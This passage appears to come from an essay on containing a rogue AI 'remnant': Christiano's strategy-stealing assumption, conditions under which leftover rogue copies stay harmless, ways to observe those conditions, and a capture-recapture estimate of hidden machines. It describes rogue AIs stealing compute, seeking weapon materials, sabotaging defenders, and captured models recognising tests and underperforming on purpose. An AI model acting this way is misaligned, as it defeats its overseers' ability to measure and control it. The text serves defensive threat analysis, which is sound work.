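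The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a more hopeful possibility, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. If people have loyal AIs as capable as the rogue ones, they can copy whatever strategies the rogue AIs use to gain influence, and people's larger share of the world's resources should keep them ahead. The assumption works fairly well for earning money or building data centres, but badly for pathogens, because defenders would only make things worse by releasing one of their own.

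A halt to AI development might help the defenders if the remnant has only modest ability. If the halt also stopped new open-weight releases, the remnant would have to improve through its own research on whatever chips it could steal, and Ngo's argument is most persuasive in that situation. Governments could also stop the training of new models while still using existing ones to guard computer systems. The exercise provides little evidence about this case because the remnant in it was already superintelligent.

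### Conditions for a harmless remnant

A remnant could stay non-catastrophic for a long time if the conditions below held. The first three matter most for hacking and the fourth for pathogens.

| Condition | How to observe it |
|---|---|
| Defenders have clearly better models | Run captured copies, the best open-weight models and the defenders' models through the same private tests |
| Fixes reach weak systems before the remnant can attack them | Measure how long hospitals, utilities and small companies take to install fixes, and hire testers to break in |
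| The remnant has little compute | Count the stolen or fraudulently rented machines that investigators find, and estimate how many they miss |
| It cannot get the materials or help it needs for a mass-casualty weapon | Place test orders with suppliers and laboratories to see whether they ask questions |
| Its copies are not becoming more dangerous | Compare the tools, notes and behaviour of copies captured at different times |
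| The defenders' AIs are reliable and stay available | Test them for sabotage, and practise shutting down other AI systems while keeping these running |

Investigators can estimate how many machines they have missed with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 40 of the remnant's machines, a second team working independently finds 50, and 20 machines were found by both. The second team has found half of the first team's machines, so it has probably found about half of all the machines. That suggests a total of about 100, of which the two teams have missed about 30. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same careless copies, and a rogue AI under pressure for years may have few careless copies left.

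Tests of captured copies could mislead investigators too, because a model may recognise a test and do badly on purpose, and the copies that defenders catch may be running older models than the copies still free. Testing the best open-weight models would give a more cautious estimate of what a remnant without stolen weights could do, since any copy with enough chips could have downloaded those models. Better tools and further training could still take a copy beyond those results, so testers would need to try the same improvements. They would also need to finish before the developer published the weights, because finding a catastrophic ability afterwards would be too late to keep the model from the remnant.
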